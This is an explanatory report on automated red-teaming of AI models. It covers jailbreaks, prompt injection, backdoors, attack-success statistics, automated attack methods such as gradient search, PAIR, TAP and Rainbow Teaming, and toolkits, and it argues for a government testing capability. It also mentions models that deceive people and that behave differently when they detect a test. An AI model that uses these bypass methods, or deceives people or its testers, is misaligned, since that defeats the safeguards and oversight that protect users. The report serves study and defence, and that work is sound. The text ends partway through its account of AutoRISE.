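# Automated red-teaming of AI systems and the case for a standing government capability

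## What red-teaming an AI system means and how results are scored

Red-teaming is testing a system by acting as an adversary who tries to make it fail. With artificial intelligence, that usually means giving an AI model, or a product built around one, inputs chosen to make it misbehave, such as by revealing information its developer wants withheld or carrying out an order from somebody other than its user. In automated red-teaming, people set the goals, and software, often a second AI model, generates, runs and scores the attacks. Developers red-team their own models, and some governments also take part, including Britain, through its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the United States, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). How much weight the results deserve depends on exactly what the testers attacked and how they counted successes.

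### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, which ran simulations for the US government during the Cold War, used red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators probe classified systems as an intruder would. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon and the CIA set up red teams, partly to challenge their colleagues' assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues want AI testers to return to this broader sense of red-teaming and to start by asking whether a project needs AI at all.

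Most current practice is narrower. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, where thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models. The goals were mild, such as getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, published that October by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), noted that typing clever prompts is more like stress-testing software than breaking into a network. Prompting also leaves out theft of the model itself and every AI system that does not take instructions in ordinary language.

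A 2023 US executive order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, thought this too vague to build rules on, since the order left open which flaws to look for, who should take part and what should happen to the findings. The six public exercises they compared had little in common. Some teams were hand-picked experts, some were crowdworkers or conference visitors, and some were language models. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour testers found.

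The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US critical infrastructure, has a narrower definition. *AI Red Teaming*, written for the agency by Spring and Bawa, treats AI red-teaming as the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems. It places this work within the testing, evaluation, verification and validation that software engineers have practised for more than four decades, and argues that the features supposedly special to AI are also found in older software. Software flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths in the 1980s, and ordinary programs can also fail unpredictably, for instance when operations run in the wrong order. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) similarly calls AI red-teaming a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming, and argues that cyber red-teamers would bring mature methods and attention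 to the components around the model.

If red-teaming is third-party work by definition, as in CISA's wording, a developer's tests of its own model do not qualify, although Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA all use the word for what their staff do. That emphasis on independence is useful for anyone considering a government role. The analogy with ordinary software, however, applies better to managing tests than to their results. A patch can permanently fix a flaw in a line of code, but nobody can list all the sentences that might mislead a language model.

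### The model and the system around it

A test may target a bare model or a complete system, including its input filters, its tools, the data it reads and the people who use it. Developers add safeguards, meaning any measures against misuse or manipulation, at both levels by training the model to refuse certain requests and putting filters around it.

A model has no single robustness score, because an attack's success rate depends on the setting the model works in and the safeguards around it. VentureBeat (2026), citing figures from Anthropic, reported that an automated attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 working as a coding agent, and on 2.09% once the surrounding safeguards were on. The setting can matter more than the safeguards. VentureBeat also reported that an attack on the earlier Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment but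 succeeded on 17.8% of first attempts when the model operated a graphical interface.

Testing only the model misses failures that arise when it exchanges data with other services. If testers examine only the full system, a good filter can hide weaknesses in the model that reappear once somebody removes the filter.

### Four kinds of attack, and what the attacker can see

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In one DEF CON challenge, for example, visitors had to get a model to reveal a credit card number that the organisers had made up. A jailbreak is universal if it works across a wide range of requests.

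In a prompt injection attack, someone, usually a stranger to the user, puts instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or a document. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a simulated case in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. One message, disguised as marketing, contains instructions to mark a contract deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the summary looks normal and the user misses the deadline. CAISI also calls this attack agent hijacking. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* attributes the problem to the design of current agents, which combine trusted instructions and untrusted data into one input.

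Adversarial examples, which are older than chatbots, are inputs, such as altered images or objects, designed to make a machine-learning system misclassify them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute that houses CAISI, describes an experiment in which researchers made a sign classifier misidentify road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. A human driver would still have recognised the signs.

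A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a secret trigger is present. In a typical laboratory example, an attacker tampers with the training images so that a small square of white pixels makes the finished model assign a label the attacker chose. Without the square, the model works normally. Ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding backdoors because an attacker will pick a trigger that almost never occurs by accident.

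Testers also differ in how much they know about the system. In a black-box test, they can send inputs and read outputs, as a customer can, but have little or no other information. In a white-box test, they have full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and can compute which changes to an input would do the most damage. NIST calls the range in between "gray-box". Black-box attacks are the most practical for an outsider. White-box tests show how a system would perform against a worst-case adversary, such as a state that has stolen the model.

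### How a manual exercise runs

A red-teaming exercise starts with a threat model, which describes the system, its relevant weaknesses and the circumstances in which someone might exploit them. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* sketches one for a company's AI assistant that can read and send email and has access to private data. An attacker with some knowledge of the assistant hides instructions in a message, and the assistant follows them and sends the company's finances or customer records to the attacker. A possible defence is to flag suspicious messages to a human. The threat model also determines what tools the testers need. CSET compares this with testing a bank vault, where a team imitating burglars needs lockpicks and a team imitating con artists needs personnel files. If the bank gives the team the wrong tools, it may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

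The tester then writes an input, reads the response, changes the wording or the whole approach, and tries again. Time limits affect what testers find. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, some testers with limited time kept returning to topics where harmful output was easy to produce, so harder areas may have gone untested.

A judge then decides which attempts succeeded. The judge may be a person, a simple program or another AI model. The email example comes from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which most scenarios had two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. A language model then graded the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on points such as whether it concealed the attack, and the attempt counted only if every grade passed a threshold of 7. The organisers set that threshold from experience in earlier contests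 and did not tune it on the new data.

The testers report what they found, which version of the system they tested, and what resources they used. The developer ranks the problems by risk, fixes what it can, and has the system retested to check that the fixes work and haven't broken anything else. Majumdar and colleagues regard red-teaming without this process as only for show.

### Attack success rate

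Results are usually scored by attack success rate, which can mean at least two things. The per-attempt rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. The per-goal rate is the share of test goals, such as "make the agent leak this file", that the attacker achieves at least once within a given number of attempts.

The success rate per attempt can be very low even for a model that someone eventually breaks. In the Gray Swan competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They broke all 13, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Contestants could try an attack and see the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

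Simple arithmetic connects the two rates. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p = 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. In 3,000 attempts it is about 95%. Software can make that many attempts cheaply, so a low success rate per attempt gives little protection unless a measure such as account bans limits the number of attempts.

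The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but in real tests the chance varies. When CAISI tried to hijack an agent into five different harmful tasks, single attempts succeeded 57% of the time on average. After 25 attempts at each task, the average success rate was 80%. If every attempt had a 57% chance, the odds of 25 straight failures on a task would have been below one in a billion, and the success rate would have been practically 100%. It was lower because some tasks were harder than others, and repetition helps much less with the hard ones. Using an average rate in the formula therefore tends to overstate how often repeated attempts succeed. The average also doesn't show which tasks are easy. In this test, running a malicious script was among the most dangerous of the five tasks and had a high success rate.

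The same arithmetic gives an upper bound on the success rate when no attack succeeds. Suppose testers draw 3,000 inputs at random and none succeeds. If the true rate were 0.1%, the probability of 3,000 failures in a row would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, and any higher rate would make it less likely. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 0.1%. Statisticians shorten this to the "rule of three", which puts the upper bound at roughly 3 divided by n after n trials without a success. Showing that a rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a success.

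That bound holds only for future inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs, and an attacker does not draw inputs at random. If one odd phrasing defeats a safeguard every time but turns up only once in a billion ordinary requests, three thousand random requests will almost certainly miss it. The bound of 0.1% will be correct for ordinary traffic, but an attacker who works out the phrasing will succeed on every try. Willison (2026), commenting on a case in which 6,000 attempts against an AI assistant had failed, pointed out that those failures did not guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would also fail.

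In CAISI's tests, the strongest existing hijacking attack succeeded 11% of the time against an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed attacks specifically for the same model and reached an 81% success rate on tasks they had not used during development.

### Comparing one exercise with another

People mostly quote success rates to show that one model is safer than another or that a new defence works. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue that the evidence often cannot support such comparisons. One study they re-examined reported 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a competing one. The 89% counted a goal as achieved if the best of 392 responses succeeded, while the 31% came from one response per goal. If each response had only a 1% chance of success, 392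 responses would yield at least one success 98% of the time. The researchers liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. They also put harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak, and achieved 83% of the goals. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had scored 88% on that model, with a slightly different judge.

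The choice of goals can also distort a score. In one widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests, ten concerned political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying would clearly break the developer's rules for only one of the ten. Judges also make mistakes, and may make more of them on one model than on another.

Participants from universities, government and industry at a December 2024 CSET workshop agreed that there were no best practices for AI red-teaming (CSET, 2025). Testers don't agree on what "breaking" a model means, and many use "red-teaming" for the separate task of measuring what a model can do. They also test for different purposes. A company may worry about banned content in a product, while a security agency may worry about help with biological weapons. Companies keep most details of their tests private, partly for good security reasons, so outsiders often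 cannot tell whether two scores rest on similar effort. CSET advises reading a result as a snapshot taken under specific conditions. An exercise can prove that a model has a weakness, but not that it has none.

Some of these problems can be fixed. CSET suggests testing each model with and without its safeguards to show what they contribute, and measuring how far testers had to alter a prompt before it worked. Comparisons are also much more reliable within a single exercise. In the Gray Swan competition, all 13 models faced the same scenarios and judging rules, participants did not know which model they were attacking, and most models drew a similar number of attackers. The seventeenfold gap between the best and worst rates therefore probably reflects differences between the models, even though a small group of skilled contestants heavily influenced the totals.

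## How automated attacks search for failures: from Perez et al. to trained attackers

Until 2022, researchers looking for harmful behaviour in language models mostly relied on people to write the test questions, which limited how many they could try. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a language model to write them instead. Their target was a DeepMind chatbot that ran on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Gopher was also the attacker that wrote the questions. The researchers trained a much smaller version of Gopher to judge whether replies were offensive, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot.

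In the simplest version, the researchers gave the attacker model the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and the model continued the list. They collected half a million different questions this way, put each one to the chatbot and ran the judge on the replies. The judge marked 3.7% of the replies as offensive, so the method found 18,444 failures without anyone writing a test question.

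Perez et al. then tried to draw offensive replies more often. Adding earlier successful questions to the attacker model's prompt as examples raised the success rate and kept the questions about as varied. Training the model further on the successful questions raised the rate by a similar amount but made the questions less varied. The highest rate came from reinforcement learning, which adjusted the attacker model's parameters to earn a reward that rose with the judge's estimate that the reply was offensive. One version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". These questions asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, which it answered badly, so the 40% mostly measured one weakness.

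Many of the failures suggested a fix. For example, one offensive joke appeared 546 times in Gopher's training data, where the developer could delete it. The researchers could also look for other harms by changing the attacker model's opening text and the judge. A program that compared replies with the training data found 1,709 replies that copied at least 13 words in a row. In 821 of these, the copied words appeared only once in the data. The attacker model also generated 100,000 requests for phone numbers, and 3,206 of the replies contained one. Some were real people's mobile numbers, and in one reply the chatbot gave a hospital's number as its own.

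Human testers had asked different kinds of questions. In an earlier collection, 36% of the questions that paid testers wrote to provoke a chatbot were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the simplest automated version. Of the 100 phrases most closely linked to offensive replies, 37 never appeared in the human testers' conversations. Perez and colleagues concluded that automated testing should complement manual testing and is not guaranteed to find every serious failure.

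### The common loop

Most automated attacks since then follow the same cycle. The software proposes inputs, sends them to the target, has a judge score the replies, selects the most promising inputs and uses them to propose new ones. It repeats the cycle until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

Selection matters most when successes are rare. Blind sampling worked on the Gopher chatbot because about one question in 27 succeeded. If a model failed on only one random question in a million, blind sampling would need about a million queries per success. A search can do better only if it has some way to measure how close an unsuccessful question came to succeeding. The main families of attack differ mostly in where that measure comes from.

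### Gradient search

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, took the hint from inside the target. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Anyone with a copy of the model can therefore work out how likely it is to give a particular reply, even one it has never given. The researchers added a string of 20 tokens to a harmful request and searched for the string that made the model most likely to begin by agreeing. In symbols, they minimised

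L(x) = −log p(y | x),

where x is the complete input, including the added string, and y is the chosen opening of the reply. If the model has a 1% chance of producing that opening, L is about 4.6. At 50% it is about 0.7, and at 100% it is zero. The search can thus measure progress long before the model actually complies. The researchers aimed only for the opening because a harmful request has many possible answers, and because a model that has begun to comply usually carries on.

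Tokens come from a fixed list, so the search cannot change one slightly, as an attacker can change the brightness of a pixel. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, there are some 640,000 ways to replace a single token, too many to test at every step. The software therefore uses the gradient, which measures how fast L would change with each part of the input, to estimate roughly which replacements would help. It draws 512 candidates from the promising ones, runs the model on each to get the exact value of L, keeps the best and repeats the process from there. Over 500 steps, this takes 512 × 500 = 256,000 evaluations.

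The researchers optimised one string on 25 harmful requests to Llama 2, which anyone can download, and it then worked on 84% of 100 new requests. The best earlier automated method worked on 35%. Companies such as OpenAI do not publish their models' weights (parameters), so Zou and colleagues optimised strings on open models and tried them on closed ones. At least one of their strings worked for 86.6% of 388 requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Longer optimisation eventually made the strings less effective on closed models, probably because they had become too closely fitted to the models used in the search. Given 30 seconds to reword each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers got nearly all of them to work.

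These results are now mainly of historical interest. The strings look like gibberish, and a simple filter can flag text to which a language model assigns very low probability. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) write in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* that existing defences easily detect such strings and that attacks on language models have had limited practical impact. The strings are also less useful to developers than natural questions, which can reveal problems that ordinary users might run into.

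### Attacker models that revise their own prompts

A person writing a jailbreak reads the refusal and tries something else. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) automated this with a method called PAIR. An attacker model receives a goal and writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the reply achieves the goal. If it does not, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the verdict, assesses its progress and writes a new version. The attacker model takes its hints from the wording of the refusal, so it needs no access to the target's weights. For each goal, the researchers ran 30 of these exchanges with up to three rounds in each, for a maximum of 90 queries.

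PAIR achieved 88% of the goals against Vicuna, an open model, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. In the same tests, gradient search achieved 2% against Llama 2, although Zou and colleagues had reported 56% for the same attack when they ran it against that model one request at a time. The two teams used different requests and different judges, among other things, which apparently explains the gap.

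Each PAIR exchange follows a single line of attack, so one bad idea can spoil the rest of the exchange. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, in which the attacker model writes several versions of a prompt at every step. An evaluator model discards the versions that are unlikely to work, then scores the target's answers to the others. The attacker writes new versions of only the prompts whose answers scored highest. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as a beam search, a standard technique that keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each step.

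The researchers tested the two changes separately, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. TAP achieved 84% of the goals, but only 48% when the attacker model wrote a single version at each step. When TAP did not discard weak versions, its success rate stayed within 12% of the full method's, but it needed nearly twice as many queries.

### Filling a grid with different attacks

PAIR and TAP stop once they have one working attack on one goal, but a developer who wants to repair a model needs many different attacks. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used quality-diversity search, a technique from evolutionary computing that keeps a grid of solutions instead of only the best one. The grid paired ten kinds of risk, such as fraud or self-harm, with ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells held the best attack found so far for that combination.

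Suppose the cell for criminal planning through role play already holds a good attack, while the cell for fraud through misspelling holds a weak one. The software favours cells with weak attacks, so it takes the role-play prompt and tries to adapt it for the fraud cell. A language model rewrites the prompt to be about fraud, then rewrites it again to use misspellings. The software discards the new prompt if it is too similar to the original. Otherwise the target answers it, and a judge model compares that answer with the answer to the prompt already in the fraud cell. The software keeps the prompt that drew the more harmful answer. The judge compares pairs because a score with a fixed maximum cannot distinguish between two attacks that both reach the maximum.

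This works because an attack designed for one kind of harm often needs only small changes to work for another. The software found fewer working attacks when the researchers made it improve each cell separately.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts worked against small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. This rate covers only prompts that survived the search, and the rate among all prompts tried may have been much lower. Without the similarity check, the rate rose to 99%, but only because the software put near-copies of the same effective prompts into many cells.

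Samvelyan and colleagues then trained Llama 2 to refuse 1,200 prompts from several such grids. On 300 similar held-out prompts, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran a new search against the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the new grid worked. A tester who only reran old attacks would have thought the model almost completely safe. This is a good reason to repeat the search whenever a developer changes a model, instead of keeping a fixed list of test prompts.

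A later version, *RainbowPlus* (2025), stores several attacks in each cell, so the search does not discard a good prompt when it finds a slightly better one.

### Training the attacker model

Gradient search, PAIR, TAP and the grid do not change the attacking software, and each new target or goal requires a new search. Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. Training takes a lot of compute, but the trained model can then write new attacks using little.

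The "invisible" questions are an example of mode collapse, in which an attacker model keeps repeating the same kind of attack. Suppose one attack succeeds 90% of the time and a hundred others succeed 60% of the time. If only success earns a reward, the attacker model does best by using the 90% attack every time. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) mentions mode collapse as a problem in several earlier projects. Perez and colleagues had tried to prevent it by penalising the attacker model for moving too far from its original way of writing. When they weakened the penalty, more attacks succeeded but the attacks were less varied.

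*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) adds a reward for novelty, which depends on what the attacker model has already tried. In simplified form, the reward is

R = S + wN,

where S is the chance of success, N is novelty on a scale from 0 to 1, and w sets how much novelty counts. With w = 0.5, the overused 90% attack earns 0.9 + 0 = 0.9, while an untried attack with a 60% success rate earns 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. The attacker model switches to the new attack, and as that one becomes familiar its novelty falls and the model has to move on again.

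If w is 0.1, the untried attack scores only 0.7, so the attacker model keeps using its most reliable attack. If w is 1, a new prompt that never works scores 1.0, so the model can score higher with new nonsense prompts than with that attack. The researchers used the same weights in all their experiments, but suggested that adjusting them automatically would make the method more robust.

### Three systems from 2026

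Most trained attackers have learned from judges designed to spot offensive or dangerous text. These judges are likely to miss newer problems, such as an agent leaking data. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA trained an attacker model to pursue any goal that a tester describes in ordinary language. A large language model first turned each goal into specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a set of marking criteria. The attacker, a fairly small model called Qwen3-8B, used the examples and disguises to write attacks, and a judge model applied the criteria. A successful attack earned 1 point, a failed one earned 0, and output with no usable attack lost 0.2.

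The trained attacker model's success rate was 85% on the goals used in training, up from 33.9% before training, and 29.4% on new goals, up from 20.9%. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the new goals. The attacker model had therefore learned something general, but much less than the 85% suggests. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since a language model judged attacks on the training goals, while programs looking for fixed patterns judged attacks on most or all of the new ones. For some new goals, every attack failed because the preparation step had changed the goal, so the attacker model was pursuing a different goal from the one the judge was checking. Training also failed to make the attacks more varied. Adding a reward for variety helped in some runs and made training collapse in others.

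In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues at the bank Capital One (2026) trained a tiny network to choose instructions for an attacker model, which they left unchanged. They started with a public collection of about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 jailbreak tactics. Combining one request with just two tactics gives more than 8 trillion possible instructions. An earlier system, WildTeaming, picked combinations at random.

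The new system treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must divide coins among slot machines with unknown odds. In each trial, the network scores 500 random combinations. Each score depends on the predicted chance of success and the uncertainty of that prediction, so the network sometimes picks a combination it has little data on. The attacker model turns the chosen combination into a prompt, the target replies, and the network learns from the judge's verdict.

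In 10,000 trials against the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, with one tactic used at a time, random choice succeeded 8.8% of the time. The bandit succeeded 15.5% of the time when set to favour exploration and 45% when set to favour what had already worked. The successful attacks on the second setting were noticeably more alike, although they still covered more separate requests than random choice did. A run of this size took 100 to 120 hours on a single graphics processor, or the equivalent across several.

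The team also ran the system on HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark with 400 harmful behaviours and its own judge. With up to 150 attempts per behaviour, the system succeeded on 93.4% of them against Llama 3, compared with 24.4% for TAP and 21.5% for PAIR. But Zymet and colleagues took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper, and the original PAIR makes at most 90 queries. Some of the gap could therefore reflect unequal numbers of attempts, the problem that Chouldechova and colleagues found in other comparisons. HarmBench's list of behaviours is also public and fixed, so developers can train on it, and a low attack success rate on a new model now shows less than it did in 2024.

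In both of these systems, the target stays the same while the attack improves. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, trained an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn, starting all three from the same base model. The attacker's reward has the form

R = success + meaning − similarity.

The success term covers several target models, which discourages attacks that exploit the quirks of just one. The meaning term rewards prompts that preserve the request for the original harmful content, and the similarity term penalizes prompts that resemble earlier successful attacks. The defender earns 1 for a safe and helpful reply, 0 for a bare refusal and −1 for an unsafe reply, so it gains little by refusing everything. The judge learns to distinguish these three kinds of reply from labels that a panel of other models assigns by vote.

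After 16 rounds, the success rate of the largest attacker against Qwen3-8B had risen from 21.8% to 67.8%. After ten rounds, the success rate of a public set of attacks against the largest defender had fallen from 31.5% to 4.6%, and its scores on reasoning tests had barely changed. The most informative experiment removed parts of the system to see what kept the attacks varied:

| How the attacker trained | Variety of attacks (higher is more varied) | Success against Nemotron Nano 8B | Success against Llama 3.1 8B |
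|---|---|---|---|
| With defender and judge, with similarity penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| With defender and judge, no penalty | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Alone, with similarity penalty | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Alone, no penalty | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The attacker that trained alone and without the penalty ended up writing almost the same prompt every time. It had the best score against the weaker model but almost never succeeded against the stronger one, so a tester who looked only at the weaker model would have chosen the worst attacker of the four. Training against an improving defender also increased variety more than the penalty did, because the attacker had to find a new attack once the defender learned to resist the old one.

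All three teams tested small or older open models. Their results show which training methods produce better attackers, but not how those attackers would do against the leading commercial models of late 2026, which usually have further safeguards around them.

### What each search needs and what it misses

| Method | Access needed | Cost in the studies above | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
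| Gradient search | The target's weights, or a similar open model | 256,000 evaluations per goal | Attacks in natural language |
| PAIR and TAP | Replies only | Usually under 100 queries per goal | Goals that nobody thought to list |
| Grid search | Replies only | 2,000 rounds to fill 100 cells | Risks and styles outside the grid |
| Reinforcement learning | Replies, plus computing power for training | Tens of thousands of training attacks | Other weaknesses, once one attack pays well |

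People designed the search procedure in all of these methods, although newer agents can rewrite the whole attack program. Access depends largely on who is testing. Perez and colleagues pointed out that a developer's own team can use the model's weights and training data and send as many queries as it can afford, while outsiders usually face query limits. A government team would have the same access only if developers chose to grant it or the law required them to.

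Every method also needs a reliable judge, at least to check the final result. Some early studies searched the reply for stock refusal phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), following Zou and colleagues, counted an attack as successful if none of about 30 such phrases appeared, so a harmless or meaningless answer could count as a success. Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges with three human experts on 100 prompts and replies. The phrase-matching judge wrongly reported a jailbreak in 23% of the harmless cases. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, at 88%, but raised false alarms in 16% of the harmless cases. The researchers chose Llama Guard, a Meta safety model that anyone can inspect, because its false alarm rate was only 7%. It also missed 47% of the real jailbreaks, so PAIR's true success rates may have been higher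 than the published ones.

False alarms matter more in a search than in a single test, because the search keeps whatever the judge rewards. If a judge wrongly marks 7% of harmless replies as successful attacks, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 20 harmless replies is 1 − 0.93^20, or about 77%. Judges probably misclassify plain refusals less often than that, but a long search has many chances to find harmless replies that they do misclassify. The choice of judge can also change the result. When Samvelyan and colleagues ran two judges on the same 1,000 prompts, one counted 8 successful jailbreaks and the other 66. People therefore need to check at least a sample of both the reported successes and the reported failures.

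Even an accurate judge detects only the harms it was built to detect, so a hate speech classifier will not flag false medical advice. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* points out that language models often fail in ways that nobody defined in advance, and proposes that testers explore what a model does in its intended setting before they build a judge.

Some harms do not show up in any single reply. Perez and colleagues found that their chatbot spoke offensively about some groups of people far more often than about others, which they could see only by comparing many replies about each group. They also had the attacker model hold whole conversations and found that offensive replies became more common as the conversations went on. PAIR would miss this gradual change because it sends each prompt to the target in a new conversation.

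Backdoors are even harder to find. These searches work by building on inputs that almost cause a failure, but a model with a well-hidden backdoor normally behaves the same whether an input is close to the secret trigger or far from it, so the search does little better than random guessing.

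## Red-teaming tools and agents that write their own attacks

Testing teams can do these searches with several free toolkits that combine published attacks with the software to run them and record the results. In newer systems, an AI agent chooses the attacks or even programs new ones. All of these tools rely on automated judges. When a target is hard to break, the attacks that a judge wrongly marks as successful can easily outnumber the real successes.

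### The parts of a toolkit

NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes a typical design. A connector sends prompts to the target and collects the replies. The target may be a model on the tester's own computer, a commercial service, or a finished application with its filters and tools in place. The attack library holds more than 190 "probes", each of which sends prompts meant to cause a particular failure, such as leaking private data. Transforms change a prompt before it is sent, for example by translating or paraphrasing it, because a model may refuse a request in plain English but comply with it in another form. A judge then checks each reply for the failure the probe was meant to cause. The software logs every attempt, lists the successful ones separately and reports a failure rate for each probe.

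Testers can apply several transforms in a row, so the number of possible tests grows quickly. Microsoft counts more than 70 transforms in its toolkit, PyRIT. Choosing three different transforms from 70 and putting them in order gives 70 × 69 × 68 = 328,440 possibilities for each prompt, so a tester can try only a tiny fraction.

Choosing attack techniques well can matter more than having many of them. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built jailbreaks from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 385 of the 500 combinations that one experienced red-teamer put together. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for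 Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Five toolkits compared

| Toolkit | Main purpose | Who maintains it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | Attacks on AI applications, including long conversations | Microsoft's AI red team and outside contributors | The expertise to choose goals, attacks and judges |
| garak | A broad scan for known weaknesses | NVIDIA and outside contributors | Failures for which nobody has written a probe |
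| promptfoo | Repeatable tests of a company's own AI application | Its original team, which OpenAI is acquiring | Independence from a leading AI developer |
| Inspect | General tests of what models can do and how they behave | UK AISI and outside contributors | A large library of attacks, and the computing infrastructure for big tests |
| Petri | Tests for deception, flattery and willingness to help with harm | Meridian Labs, a nonprofit | A thorough search for ways past a model's safeguards |

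Microsoft presents its toolkit, *PyRIT*, as suitable for both automated and human-led testing. When it first released PyRIT in 2024, Microsoft wrote that automation was needed for scale but could not replace manual probing. The consultancy Rubinlake reports on its page *PyRIT Assess* that version 1.0 came out in July 2026. It advises companies not to let PyRIT's verdicts automatically block a software release, because the toolkit's AI judges are inconsistent and raise false alarms.

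Ownership matters when a buyer or a government uses a toolkit to compare rival companies' models. Because of the promptfoo deal, anyone who uses promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's will depend on software that OpenAI controls. When it announced the deal, OpenAI promised to keep developing the open-source version. The *Red teaming* page on its developer site recommends promptfoo and offers large customers a managed red-teaming service. Anthropic, by contrast, launched Petri in October 2025 and later handed it to Meridian Labs so that others would see the results as neutral.

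In Petri, an "auditor" model acts out a situation with the target, and a judge model scores the transcript. For the first release, Anthropic ran 111 starting instructions on 14 models and found, among other things, models that deceived people or helped with misuse. UK AISI has since used Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research. A known weakness is that models can often tell they are being tested, and may then behave differently than in real use. Petri 3.0 has an add-on that makes the test more realistic by using the real product's instructions and surrounding software.

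Inspect is the closest of the five to government infrastructure. UK AISI released it in May 2024 and reports in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* that other government institutions have adopted it. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, dropped its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect. More than 200 ready-made tests are available for Inspect, mostly of skills and behaviour. The institute says that teams also need computing power, a safe place to run untrusted code and a way to audit their use of outside models, and that most have had to build all this themselves. It publishes its own designs in the playbook.

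PyRIT, garak and promptfoo focus on language models and the applications built on them. A team that wants to test an image classifier with altered pictures needs other software, such as Microsoft's older Counterfit. This is a serious gap for armed forces, which also use AI to recognise objects.

### AutoRISE: an agent that edits the attack program

In the searches described earlier, people design the program, and software improves the prompts or the model that writes them. In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) let an AI agent rewrite the program itself. All three work at Microsoft, which offers its cloud customers a red-teaming agent built on PyRIT.

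The agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, could edit a single file. It held the prompt templates, the settings and the logic for choosing an attack. A separate test program, which the agent could not change, ran each version for five minutes, had three judge models vote on every reply, and calculated a score:

S = 0.6 × success + 0.1 × (variety + novelty + harms covered + targets covered).

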